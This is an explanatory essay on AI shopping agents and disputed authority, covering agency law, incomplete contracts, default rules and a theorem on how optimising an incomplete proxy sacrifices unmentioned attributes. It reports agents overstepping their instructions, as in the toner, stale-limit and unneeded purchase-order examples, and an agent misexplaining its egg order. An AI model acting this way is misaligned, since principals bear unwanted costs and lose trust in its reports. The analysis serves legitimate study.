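# Incomplete instructions in delegated purchases, and disputes over what the agent was authorised to do

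## What is a delegated purchase, and what does it mean for it to be authorised?

A delegated purchase is one that a buyer asks an agent to carry out. The agent may be an employee, a broker, a friend or, now, a piece of software. The buyer gives an instruction and the agent turns it into an order. Sometimes the buyer then objects that the agent had no authority to place that order.

The law firm FBT Gibbons gives an example in an article on AI agents that buy things. An office manager tells an agent to "reorder the usual printer toner". The usual cartridge is out of stock. To keep the office from running out, the agent picks a substitute, buys it from a seller the office has never used, and pays extra for overnight delivery. The charge goes on the company card, and the manager disputes it as unauthorised.

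The seller can show a completed order, a confirmed payment and a delivered cartridge. The company behind the agent can show that its settings allowed substitutes and that the total stayed under the spending limit. The manager can answer that the instruction didn't mention a new seller or an overnight premium, and that the agent went ahead without checking. These statements are all true and don't contradict one another, so the dispute is hard to settle by looking up more facts about the order.

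The manager here is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. (Strictly, the manager's employer is the principal and the manager is one of its agents, but treating the manager as the buyer doesn't change the dispute.) The *agent* is the person or software that acts for the principal. A human assistant could have received the same instruction and made the same choices. Software that does this is usually called an *AI agent*, though lawyers disagree about whether a program can legally be an agent. The *seller* is the third party the agent deals with. An AI agent also has a *provider*, the company that builds or runs it, for which a human assistant has no real equivalent.

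How much of a purchase the principal delegates varies widely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes a cautious payment tool. The AI agent assembles the purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. An office manager who had approved a screen showing the substitute cartridge and its full price would have little basis for disputing the order. OpenAI expects users later to let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. The toner order belongs to that looser arrangement. According to FBT Gibbons, authority is fairly easy to establish when the user has picked the product, the seller and the price and the software only completes the checkout. It is harder to establish when the software compares sellers or swaps products, because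 the software is then turning a goal into a particular order.

### Four questions about one order

People who argue about whether a purchase was "authorised" are often asking different questions. There are at least four such questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Authentication* concerns whether the right account was used. In the toner purchase it was, because the agent logged in to the office's own account and paid with the office's own card. A password or device check can establish this, but not which cartridges the agent was authorised to buy.

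*Permission* is a technical setting that lets an AI agent act, such as a spending limit or a list of acceptable sellers. A computer can check an order against such settings before payment, and the toner order passed. But each setting covers little. FBT Gibbons asks whether a user who allows up to $500 for office supplies has also allowed the agent to change brands, buy from an unfamiliar seller, or take on a subscription bundled with the goods. The $500 limit does not help with any of these questions.

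*Preference* is what the principal wants. The manager did not want this cartridge at this price, or at least does not want it now. A preference may concern something the principal never mentioned, or never thought about until the bill arrived.

*Authority* is the legal power to act that the principal has given the agent. It depends on what the principal communicated and what the agent could reasonably infer from it. A preference that the manager kept private, and that the agent had no way of knowing, does not by itself narrow that authority. Authority also differs from permission, meaning what the software allows the agent to do. A spending limit the manager typed in is decent evidence of what the manager was willing to allow. A default the provider chose, on a settings page the manager never opened, is much weaker evidence, even though the software treats the two alike.

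In each of the first four rows below, a small change to the toner order is enough to make one answer no while the other three are yes.

| What happens | Authentication: right account? | Permission: settings allow it? | Preference: result wanted? | Authority: agent empowered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager agrees to the substitute beforehand and likes it, but the agent orders through a former employee's login that still works | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
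| The manager writes "pay whatever overnight delivery costs", but the spending limit is still too low and the checkout rejects the order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The manager writes "if it's out of stock, get the closest match"; the agent does, and the manager dislikes the print quality | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The manager writes "no substitutes without asking me"; the agent buys one anyway, and it is the one the manager would have picked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
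| The order as it actually happened | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

The smudgy cartridge and the lucky guess are the two cases people most easily get wrong. A buyer who tells the agent to find the closest match accepts some risk that the match will disappoint, so the purchase is still authorised if the cartridge smudges. An agent that was told to ask first exceeds its authority by buying without asking, even if it guesses well, though a manager who is happy with the purchase is unlikely to complain.

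Research on shopping software has mostly measured whether an agent can find an item the user would like. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) argue that this leaves out how far the agent may go towards buying the item without checking with the user. Their example is a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. Whether the agent should buy it unprompted still depends on how good the product information is, whether she could return the shoe, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether the claimed urgency is real. They use one function for how well a product fits a user and another for the furthest step the agent may properly take alone, and argue that a high value of the first does not guarantee a high value of the second. Similarly, a toner cartridge that works perfectly does not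 settle whether the agent should have bought it from a stranger at a premium.

Shimizu and colleagues use "permission" to mean how far the user would let the agent go, and "credential authority" to mean the technical ability to transact, which the table above calls permission. Neither is legal authority. The people who judged cases for their study role-played a shopper from a written profile and said how far they would let an agent go. A court would look at what a real principal had conveyed to a real agent, which may be more or less than the principal would have allowed if asked.

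Ordinary buyers seem to distinguish between getting help with a purchase and giving up the decision. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let the agent complete a purchase alone. An office manager who says "reorder" may well be among the majority who would not, and mean something closer to "get it ready for me", but that isn't clear from the word alone.

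### The legal terms

American lawyers usually take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a statute. The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) base nearly everything on the idea of a *manifestation*, which is anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish or assent to another person. The manager's instruction is a manifestation, and past orders that the manager placed or approved may be too.

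An agent has *actual authority* to do something when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. If the usual cartridge had been in stock at the usual seller, the agent would clearly have had actual authority to buy it.

*Implied authority* is the part of actual authority that covers unstated acts necessary or incidental to the task. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, pairs it with *express authority*, which covers what the principal directly told the agent to do. An instruction to reorder toner surely covers an ordinary delivery charge, even though nobody told the agent to pay for delivery. The manager and the provider disagree about whether it also covers an overnight premium, or a different cartridge from an unfamiliar seller.

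*Apparent authority* is an agent's power to bind the principal when the seller reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent is authorised. It depends on what reached the seller, so a private instruction to the agent may not matter. The toner seller had never dealt with this office before and may have seen only an order and a valid card.

Implied and apparent authority are easy to confuse. FBT Gibbons at one point uses "apparent authority" for acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's instructions, but those acts fall under implied authority. The distinction matters in a dispute because the two require different evidence. Implied authority depends on the dealings between the manager and the agent, while apparent authority depends on what the manager's conduct led the seller to believe.

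Ratification is the principal's later acceptance of an act that was not authorised when the agent did it. DeMott, who was the Reporter (lead drafter) of the Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that an effective ratification binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority all along. Under *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western United States), the principal must consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager who reads the invoice, notices the new seller and the overnight charge, and replies "fine, we'll keep it" has ratified the order, but one who approves the invoice without noticing that anything had changed has a good argument that they never made that decision.

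A manager can therefore be right that the agent had no authority at the moment of purchase and still lose the dispute, because apparent authority or ratification may bind the office anyway. Who must finally bear the cost is a separate question, and payment law has its own rules on it.

### How this differs from fraud

A cardholder who reports an unauthorised charge is normally reporting that somebody copied the card number or took over the account and placed an order without the cardholder's involvement. Sellers and payment companies have designed their defences to stop this kind of theft. FBT Gibbons note that fraud models check for stolen credentials, account takeovers and devices that do not match the customer's usual ones.

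The toner order would trigger none of these alarms, because the agent, the account and the seller are all genuine. The manager did ask for toner but complains that the agent went further than the request, and proof that the login was real does not answer that complaint. But the dispute may look just like a theft to the seller, because it can arrive as a fraud claim or as a *chargeback*, in which a cardholder's bank takes a card payment back from the seller. The seller then sends the evidence that usually wins such cases, an authenticated session and proof of delivery, which responds to an accusation of theft that the manager never made.

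Nobody needs to have acted in bad faith, either. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The payments clear and the merchants supply exactly what the agent ordered. Wagman comments that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that current payment systems can verify only the first. Her example is in one way easier than the toner purchase, because if the family named its dates, comparing the booking with the instructions shows that the agent broke them. The office manager said nothing about substitutes, new sellers or delivery speed. These are *gaps*, matters that arise in the purchase and that the principal's instructions do not settle, so comparing the order with the instructions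 cannot show whether the agent filled them correctly.

### Why the question matters now

Until recently, arguments like the manager's were mostly about human assistants or brokers, because shopping software did little more than carry out the buyer's own click. AI agents now choose products as well, often badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a trial from autumn 2026 in which the card network Visa told 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper's needs. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether a television had to work with a games console.

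The test covered only three products, and the 57% combines purchases with suggestions, so we can't infer from it how often an agent acting alone would buy the wrong thing. The trade is also still small. Wahba cites an analysis that attributes under 1% of retailers' web traffic to AI assistants, and only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions. But large retailers spent 2026 adapting their shops and websites for these agents, expecting customers to accept them. If they do, more buyers will, like the office manager, have a valid charge on their card for something they did not quite ask for.

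## Why can a buyer not spell out every contingency in advance?

The office manager who wrote "reorder the usual printer toner" might have prevented this dispute with a longer instruction, but it would still have left something out. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem in contracts for decades, under the name *incomplete contract theory*. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance that could affect the deal, and hardly any real contract does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an offer to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The buyer presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the offer includes neither exception.

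Unlike a contract, an instruction to an agent has one author, the buyer, and the agent is supposed to be on the buyer's side. There is less haggling, but the buyer still has to guess what the agent will find when it goes to buy.

### How the gaps arise

Some gaps concern things the buyer never thought of. If the manager never pictured an empty shelf, she or he had no reason to mention substitutes. Katz (2005) observes in *Contractual Incompleteness* that people give limited attention to their negotiations, write in ordinary language with its ambiguities, and routinely overlook the gaps until they disagree. With more care, the manager would have thought of the empty shelf, but some delays have causes that almost nobody would think of, such as a container ship stuck across the Suez Canal.

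Other gaps are ones the buyer does foresee and skips anyway, because it takes time to think a case through and write it down.

A buyer may also want something that no outsider could check afterwards. Suppose the manager had written "only use sellers that seem reliable". A willing assistant could act on that, but a bank employee handling the dispute months later could hardly tell how reliable the seller had seemed. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, build their theory on facts like this, which both parties can observe but neither can prove to a court. Such a term is still worth including in an instruction to a cooperative agent, although it would have little point in a contract between rivals and won't do much to settle an argument later.

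Buyers also have tacit preferences, which they can't readily put into words. After years of smudged letters, the manager may recognise a bad cartridge from the product photo without being able to define what makes it look bad. The order history may still show this preference, because the manager has been avoiding such cartridges.

Finally, the buyer may have no preference until they see the options. Many people could decide whether having toner tomorrow instead of Thursday is worth $18 only by looking at the two delivery choices and thinking about the week ahead. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* when a person works it out while comparing options. The manager could not have included this preference in even the most careful instruction, and earlier orders would not show it.

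People also leave gaps on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons, including that the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Waiting can be much easier than specifying everything in advance. In their model, Grossman and Hart assume that nobody can describe beforehand how a decision should depend on every possible state of the world, but that once the actual state is known, only a few points matter and the parties can settle them easily. On the day of the toner order there were three such points: the substitute, the new seller and the overnight charge. If asked, the manager could have settled all three in under a minute.

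### What a complete instruction would cost

The manager could not have settled everything beforehand because there were too many possible cases. Suppose eight features of the order can vary: whether the usual cartridge is available, its price, the delivery time, the seller, the brand of any substitute, the number of pages it prints, the return terms, and whether the seller bundles in a subscription. If each feature has three possible states, such as the usual cartridge being in stock, delayed or discontinued, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. At ten seconds each, the manager would need a little over 18 hours to say what the agent should do in every case. A ninth feature would triple that to nearly 55 hours.

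A sensible buyer writes general rules, such as a maximum delivery charge, rather than listing every combination. Each rule covers thousands of combinations. If the eight features were independent, 24 short statements would be enough, but they affect one another. An overnight premium may be worth paying if the printer is empty but not if the order could wait, and an unfamiliar seller's low price may be worth accepting only if the office can return the goods. The manager can handle some of this by writing instructions for each pair of features, but there are 28 pairs with nine combinations each.

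| What the manager writes down | Number of statements | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One statement for each state of each feature | 24 | 4 minutes |
| One for each combination of two features | 252 | 42 minutes |
| One for each combination of all eight | 6,561 | 18 hours |

So a buyer can cover many of the contingencies with far less than 18 hours of work, but even 42 minutes is far too long to spend on a toner cartridge. And the table includes only features the manager has already thought of.

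It makes more sense to decide clause by clause. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, trace the idea to the economist Steven Shavell, who modelled parties that leave a term out when writing it costs more than they expect to gain from it. For a buyer, a clause is worth writing only if *p × L > c*, where *p* is the probability that the situation comes up, *L* is the loss the clause would then prevent, and *c* is the cost of writing it.

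A clause is worth writing only if its expected saving exceeds the cost of writing it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the manager's time is worth $60 an hour and each clause takes 20 seconds to write, which costs about 33 cents. If there is a 10% chance that the usual cartridge is out of stock, and a bad substitute would cost the office $40 in wasted money and trouble, a clause on substitutes saves an expected $4, so the manager should write it. If there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a courier strike begins halfway through delivery and causes a $60 loss, a clause on strikes saves an expected 3 cents, so the manager should leave it out.

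The strike clause can be worth writing if the manager can reuse it. Over 50 orders, it would save an expected $1.50, which is more than the 33 cents it costs to write once. This is the basic economic argument for standing rules, which a user sets in advance for a whole class of purchases.

The rule can't help with a case that nobody has thought of, because the buyer has no *p* to put into it. Even a buyer who applies the rule perfectly will sometimes lose money because of a gap in the instructions. For example, it isn't careless to leave courier strikes out of an instruction to buy toner, even though somebody will eventually order toner during one.

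### Who decides what nobody wrote down

If gaps are unavoidable, it matters who fills them. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared two ways of hiring someone. The parties to a sales contract fix the task in advance, whereas a worker under an employment contract takes a wage and lets the employer choose the tasks later, within limits. The employer gains from this arrangement when it is hard to predict which task will be most useful. The worker can accept it when they have little preference among the possible tasks, or when the wage makes up for the worse ones.

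Simon elsewhere used the term *zone of acceptance* for the range of orders that a worker will follow without objecting. According to Wikiwand's article *Administrative Behavior*, he said in 1988 that he had derived the idea from Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about management.

The idea also applies to a delegated purchase, but the roles are partly swapped. The agent makes the choice and the buyer has to live with it, so the buyer's zone is the one that matters. The manager might accept any delivery day this week but not a premium for overnight delivery. By Simon's reasoning, the manager should leave open the matters on which every likely outcome would be acceptable and fix the others. This is more practical than listing every case, but buyers must know roughly where their own zones end.

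In Simon's model the employer keeps the right to choose. Grossman and Hart asked more generally who has that right when a contract doesn't cover a decision. They distinguished *specific rights*, which the contract spells out, from *residual rights of control*, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells better than expected, so the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether to do it, and can charge more for agreeing.

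Giving one party the residual rights takes them away from the other, which can do harm. A printer who no longer controls the press has less reason to put effort into the business, because the publisher can take the benefit. In a later lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart says residual control rights are like any other good in that some allocations are more efficient than others. Sometimes one owner should hold all the rights, and sometimes they should be split.

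In the toner purchase, the manager's side owns the money, so ownership implies that the manager should decide whatever the instruction left open. But the AI agent handled the checkout, and for a few seconds it controlled money that it neither owned nor stood to lose. The case fits Grossman and Hart's theory badly because their owners profit or suffer from the decisions they make. It also suggests that a provider's default settings matter so much because they determine which of the remaining choices the software makes by itself and which go back to the buyer.

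### Default rules

When a contract doesn't address an issue and the parties can't agree on it, a court has to apply some rule. A *default rule* is a term that the law supplies unless the parties write a different one. Many scholars think defaults should match what most parties would have chosen, which saves those parties the trouble of writing it down. Lawyers call these rules *majoritarian*.

A person with unusual needs may keep quiet about them, because revealing them would raise the price. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes respond with a *penalty default*, a rule that this person would dislike, to make them speak up and contract around it. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle. The court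 refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no way of knowing that a delay would stop the mill. Under that rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. American sales law treats missing quantities similarly. A court will usually fill in a reasonable price if the parties omitted one, but it generally won't supply a quantity, because the parties can easily state one.

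In the toner purchase, only the manager knows how urgently the office needs toner, and only the provider knows how its software ranks sellers and whether any of them pay to rank higher. A rule of "no substitutes unless the buyer allows them" would push the manager to disclose the urgency. A rule that made the provider pay for purchases resulting from an undisclosed ranking method would push the provider to disclose the method. Either rule works only if the party it targets knows about it, and a buyer who never opens the settings page probably won't. Agency law already defaults to implied authority when instructions are silent.

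Good defaults for purchases in general may also be impossible to write. Schwartz and Scott argue in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that the common law's lasting defaults are rules that courts can apply almost regardless of context. To award market damages, for instance, a court needs to know only the difference between the market price and the contract price. Schwartz and Scott say that scholars and law reformers who wanted to supply more tailored rules lacked the local knowledge to make them efficient, and fell back on vague standards. Their article is about commercial contracts, but the point seems at least as strong for shopping. A general rule can settle who pays for late delivery but not whether a particular office minds a different brand of toner, and most gaps in an order for toner concern preferences like that.

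### What happens to the features nobody mentions

Gaps in a buyer's instructions matter because an agent that works hard towards the stated goals can have a reason to give up whatever the buyer left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The gaps would be fairly harmless if the agent filled them at random or left things as they were.

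In their model, a principal's utility, *U*, depends on *L* attributes of the world and increases with each of them. The agent receives a *proxy*, an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A constraint limits what is achievable, so past a certain point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. In a purchase, the limit might come from the budget or from what sellers are willing to offer. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

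Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. For example, if an agent told to find cheap toner has chosen a seller whose reliability is above the minimum, it could still accept a slightly less reliable seller in exchange for a slightly lower price. That would raise the proxy, which counts price but not reliability, so the agent has not finished optimising. The same argument applies to any unmentioned attribute, and it doesn't require the agent to be hostile or even careless.

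They point out that ending up at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions for real harm. The first is that, for any level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This rules out a principal for whom ever cheaper toner could make up for ever worse sellers. Diminishing returns are enough to guarantee compactness, given some technical assumptions. The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to make things really bad. If both hold, an agent that pursues any incomplete proxy without limit will eventually push the principal's utility below any given level. Compactness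 is also necessary for this guarantee, because without it the agent could maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that no attribute can fall below zero. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5 and the designer a utility of 20. If the system then maximises only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. This partial sum, the system's proxy for utility, rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the designer's actual utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

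A single toner order doesn't meet all of these assumptions. The agent chooses from a finite list of offers and then stops, so it never optimises without limit. A spending limit also caps how much the office can lose on the price. But it doesn't protect features that have no price, such as the security of the card details if the seller is dishonest. I would use the theorem to predict which features are likely to suffer, but not how large the loss will be.

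The risk grows with the number of offers an agent compares, because the cheapest of five thousand sellers is more likely than the cheapest of five to have saved money on something the buyer forgot to mention, rather than simply being efficient. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a related lesson from economic research on human workers. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be the better contract. By the same reasoning, a buyer may do better to ask for "a reasonable price" than for "the cheapest", even when the buyer wants a low price.

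One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to have the agent keep every unmentioned attribute at its current value, so that any gain on the stated attributes is a real gain. For toner, this would mean the same brand, seller and delivery speed as last time. The rule is good for most reorders, but it fails when the usual cartridge is out of stock, because the agent can then follow it only by buying nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

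In the other remedy, the principal updates the proxy as things change. There is a proof that this can produce steady improvement if the proxy always names the attributes that matter most at the time, the agent gives things up only in exchange for gains on the proxy, and the agent doesn't move faster than the principal can react. A three-second checkout fails the last condition unless the agent pauses.

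### Can a capable agent infer the rest?

One objection is that a good agent doesn't need to be told all this. The agent in the theorem has no information about the principal's wishes beyond the proxy, whereas a modern language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing that people dislike being cheated. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that training models to follow instructions better also makes them better at inferring the missing parts of a request. The objection is to the theorem's model as a description of such an agent, not to the mathematics, and it seems largely right.

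Arbel and Hoffman provide the best evidence that the rest of a contract can often show what the parties agreed on a missing term. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, which was twice as good as chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time, and large language models 88%. When the researchers rewrote other terms of a contract, the models' predictions changed in the direction the new terms implied, so the predictions weren't based only on standard terms. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that "true gaps", where the parties never agreed on anything, are rarer than scholars have supposed.

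But a negotiated contract contains much more evidence than a manager's five-word instruction to buy toner. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about a third of the models' success came from the contract's specific language. The other two-thirds came from general expectations about how such deals work, which an agent can also apply to a toner order. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. An agent is therefore likely to guess well for an office with ordinary preferences, and less well for one with an unusual printer or an objection to a particular supplier, unless past orders give it a clue.

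The test also had a correct answer for every question, because the parties had written one. But when a buyer forms a preference only at the checkout, the agent has no existing answer to find. It can only predict, perhaps accurately, what the buyer would decide on seeing the options.

Other gaps depend on facts the agent can't see. The overnight premium is wasted if there are two spare cartridges in a cupboard, but worth paying if there are none and a large mailing goes out tomorrow. Even a very intelligent agent can't know which is true unless somebody has recorded it where the agent can look. Riedl and Desai describe a similar difficulty with an agent that buys groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. It must weigh the higher price of eggs against going without a staple food, and its usual aim of getting the best price doesn't settle that.

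Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because people generally blame those who break things. The worker has inferred a *norm*, a standard that a community shares, rather than a *preference*, which belongs to an individual. They argue that teaching an AI system to read norms is a different research problem from teaching it preferences. In a purchase, norms are easier to infer because thousands of other buyers provide evidence of them. An agent can know that no office wants counterfeit toner without knowing anything about the office it is buying for, but it can't tell from that whether this office would pay extra for speed.

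Even a perfectly loyal agent may not know what would benefit the principal when instructions are incomplete. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit, partly because the principal can't make every desire explicit. That duty prohibits an agent from choosing a $450 item over the same item at $425 because the seller has a deal with the agent's provider, but it doesn't supply the principal's unstated preferences.

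Errors also add up across gaps. Suppose an order contains eight gaps and an agent fills each one correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all eight right in about 36% of orders. Many of the mistakes in the other 64% would fall within the buyer's zone of acceptance and go unnoticed, so buyers would dispute a much smaller share of orders. But broader tasks contain more gaps. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes or must respect limits the user never stated.

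Buyers may even write less when their agents are better at inferring what they want. In the earlier example, a clause on substitutes was worth $4 to the manager and cost 33 cents. If the agent would choose an acceptable substitute 95% of the time without the clause, the clause prevents only a twentieth of the expected loss, or 20 cents, and is no longer worth writing. A manager with a very good agent can therefore reasonably send a shorter instruction than one with a poor agent, but will have less written evidence of what was wanted on the rare occasion when the agent guesses wrong.

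## Where do the unaddressed details come from in an actual purchase?

An agent told to "reorder the usual printer toner" has to determine the exact product, seller, price, delivery date and card before it can pay. The instruction settles very little of this, and different details are missing at each stage of the purchase.

### The toner order, stage by stage

Even interpreting the request requires the agent to choose which cartridge is the "usual" one. FBT Gibbons lists five candidates: the last one the office bought, the one it buys most often, the manager's preferred brand, whatever the employer's approved supplier sells, and the one most recently in stock. In many offices all five are the same cartridge, but they differ if the office has two printers or if somebody bought a different brand last month because it was on sale.

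The agent then has to search, and the manager hasn't told it how hard to look. With toner, the listed price can mislead. A $60 cartridge that prints 1,500 pages costs 4 cents a page, and an $80 cartridge that prints 4,000 pages costs 2 cents, but the agent may have to open both listings to find the page counts. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and faced an artificial cost for inspecting product details. Real agents face a similar constraint, because every page they open takes time and computing power. If the agent never looks at a better cartridge, the manager won't learn that from the order confirmation.

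Once it has several offers, the agent must rank them, but the manager gave no hint of how many dollars a day's delay is worth. Software often ranks products differently from the people it serves. Consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Shoppers turn down most of what they see in ordinary shops too, so this figure isn't an error rate. But rejecting a suggestion takes no effort, whereas a buyer who rejects a delivered order has to return it or dispute it.

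Because the usual cartridge is out of stock, the agent also has to decide how closely a substitute must match it. The agent could insist on the same brand, insist on a cartridge that prints the same number of pages, or accept anything that fits the printer. A cartridge from another maker might fit and cost half as much, but an office that leases its printer may have agreed not to use other makers' cartridges.

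To complete a checkout with a new seller, the agent has to accept the seller's terms on matters such as returns, warranties and how disputes will be settled. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) points out that the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's own provider may each add terms. The manager sees none of these terms and never told the agent which ones would be unacceptable.

At checkout, the agent may have to choose between a company card, an account with the supplier and somebody's personal card saved in the browser. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase. The same article reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking AI agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers have given them. If a bank refuses the company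 card, the agent also has to decide, without instructions, whether it may try a different one.

Finally, the agent must choose how fast the toner should arrive and whether to pay extra for faster delivery. It may also have to pick a day when somebody will be in the office to sign for it.

One gap in the instructions often leads to another. The agent needed a substitute only because the usual cartridge was out of stock. It bought the substitute from a new seller, with new terms, and the risk of running out made overnight delivery look worthwhile. If the agent had asked before choosing a substitute and the manager had replied "just wait for the usual one", none of the later questions would have come up.

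### Gaps and mistakes

An agent can place a bad order even when the user's instructions have no gap. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes three ways an agent's action can depart from a request. The agent can use the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel and it sends Daniel $30. It can use the right tool with the wrong details, such as an amount that appears nowhere in the request. Or it can pick one of several plausible interpretations without checking, as when a user tells it to "handle" some payment requests and it pays the overdue ones. Only the third involves a gap, since in the first two the user had already specified what the agent got wrong.

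She and her colleagues also distinguish ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which occurs when the words and the available context together still fit more than one course of action. "The usual toner" is clear in an office that has only ever bought one type of cartridge, but underspecified in an office with two printers.

A grocery order from November 2026 probably didn't result from incomplete instructions, although it looks as if it did. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the investor Matt Smith gave his AI agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, Smith checked out himself, and 72 eggs arrived. When he asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but the list had no such line. Smith hadn't left out a detail that the agent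 needed to supply, so a more careful list would not have prevented the mistake, but checking the cart would have.

### Seven kinds of gap

Genuine gaps differ in what the buyer left out and when the gap arose. The simplest kind comes from a word with several meanings, such as "usual". Buyers rarely notice the ambiguity because they have only one meaning in mind.

With *a missing feature*, the buyer's words are clear but leave out a requirement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent worked from an interview of under ten minutes and could not consult its principal again before closing a deal. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but he had not told it to avoid things he already had, which hardly anyone would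 think to mention. Anthropic says it would not recommend deploying agents in the real world with so little human involvement.

*An unstated limit* leaves the agent with no stopping point. The manager wanted toner soon but didn't say how much extra the office would pay to get it quickly. A limit can make an otherwise open instruction fairly safe. Another participant in Anthropic's market told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Although she had left almost everything except the price to the agent, there was little to argue about afterwards.

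*A changed circumstance* leaves a gap in an instruction that was once sufficient, as the empty shelf did. Sometimes the change removes the reason to buy at all. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on how to test agents reliably, includes a simulated business task in which an agent worked out that existing stock covered the only customer order it should accept. It created a purchase order anyway, commenting that this was "not strictly necessary". That was a mistake, because the agent already knew the stock was sufficient, but an agent that couldn't check the stock would have faced a real gap in its instructions.

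*Conflicting instructions* may look consistent until the agent sees the actual offers. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and will spend up to $100. One carrier charges $95 and another $75, and they think an agent could reasonably choose the $95 carrier if the cheaper one had been having problems. But if the only carrier that can meet the deadline charges $150, the agent must either deliver late or overspend, and the principal hasn't said which is worse. Riedl and Desai suggest that an agent who exceeds its authority by spending $150 would owe the extra $50. But a principal who would lose a large contract by missing the deadline might happily pay it.

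*A stale instruction* is one that the principal has since changed, or would change if they thought about it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example. A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that they meant to type $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

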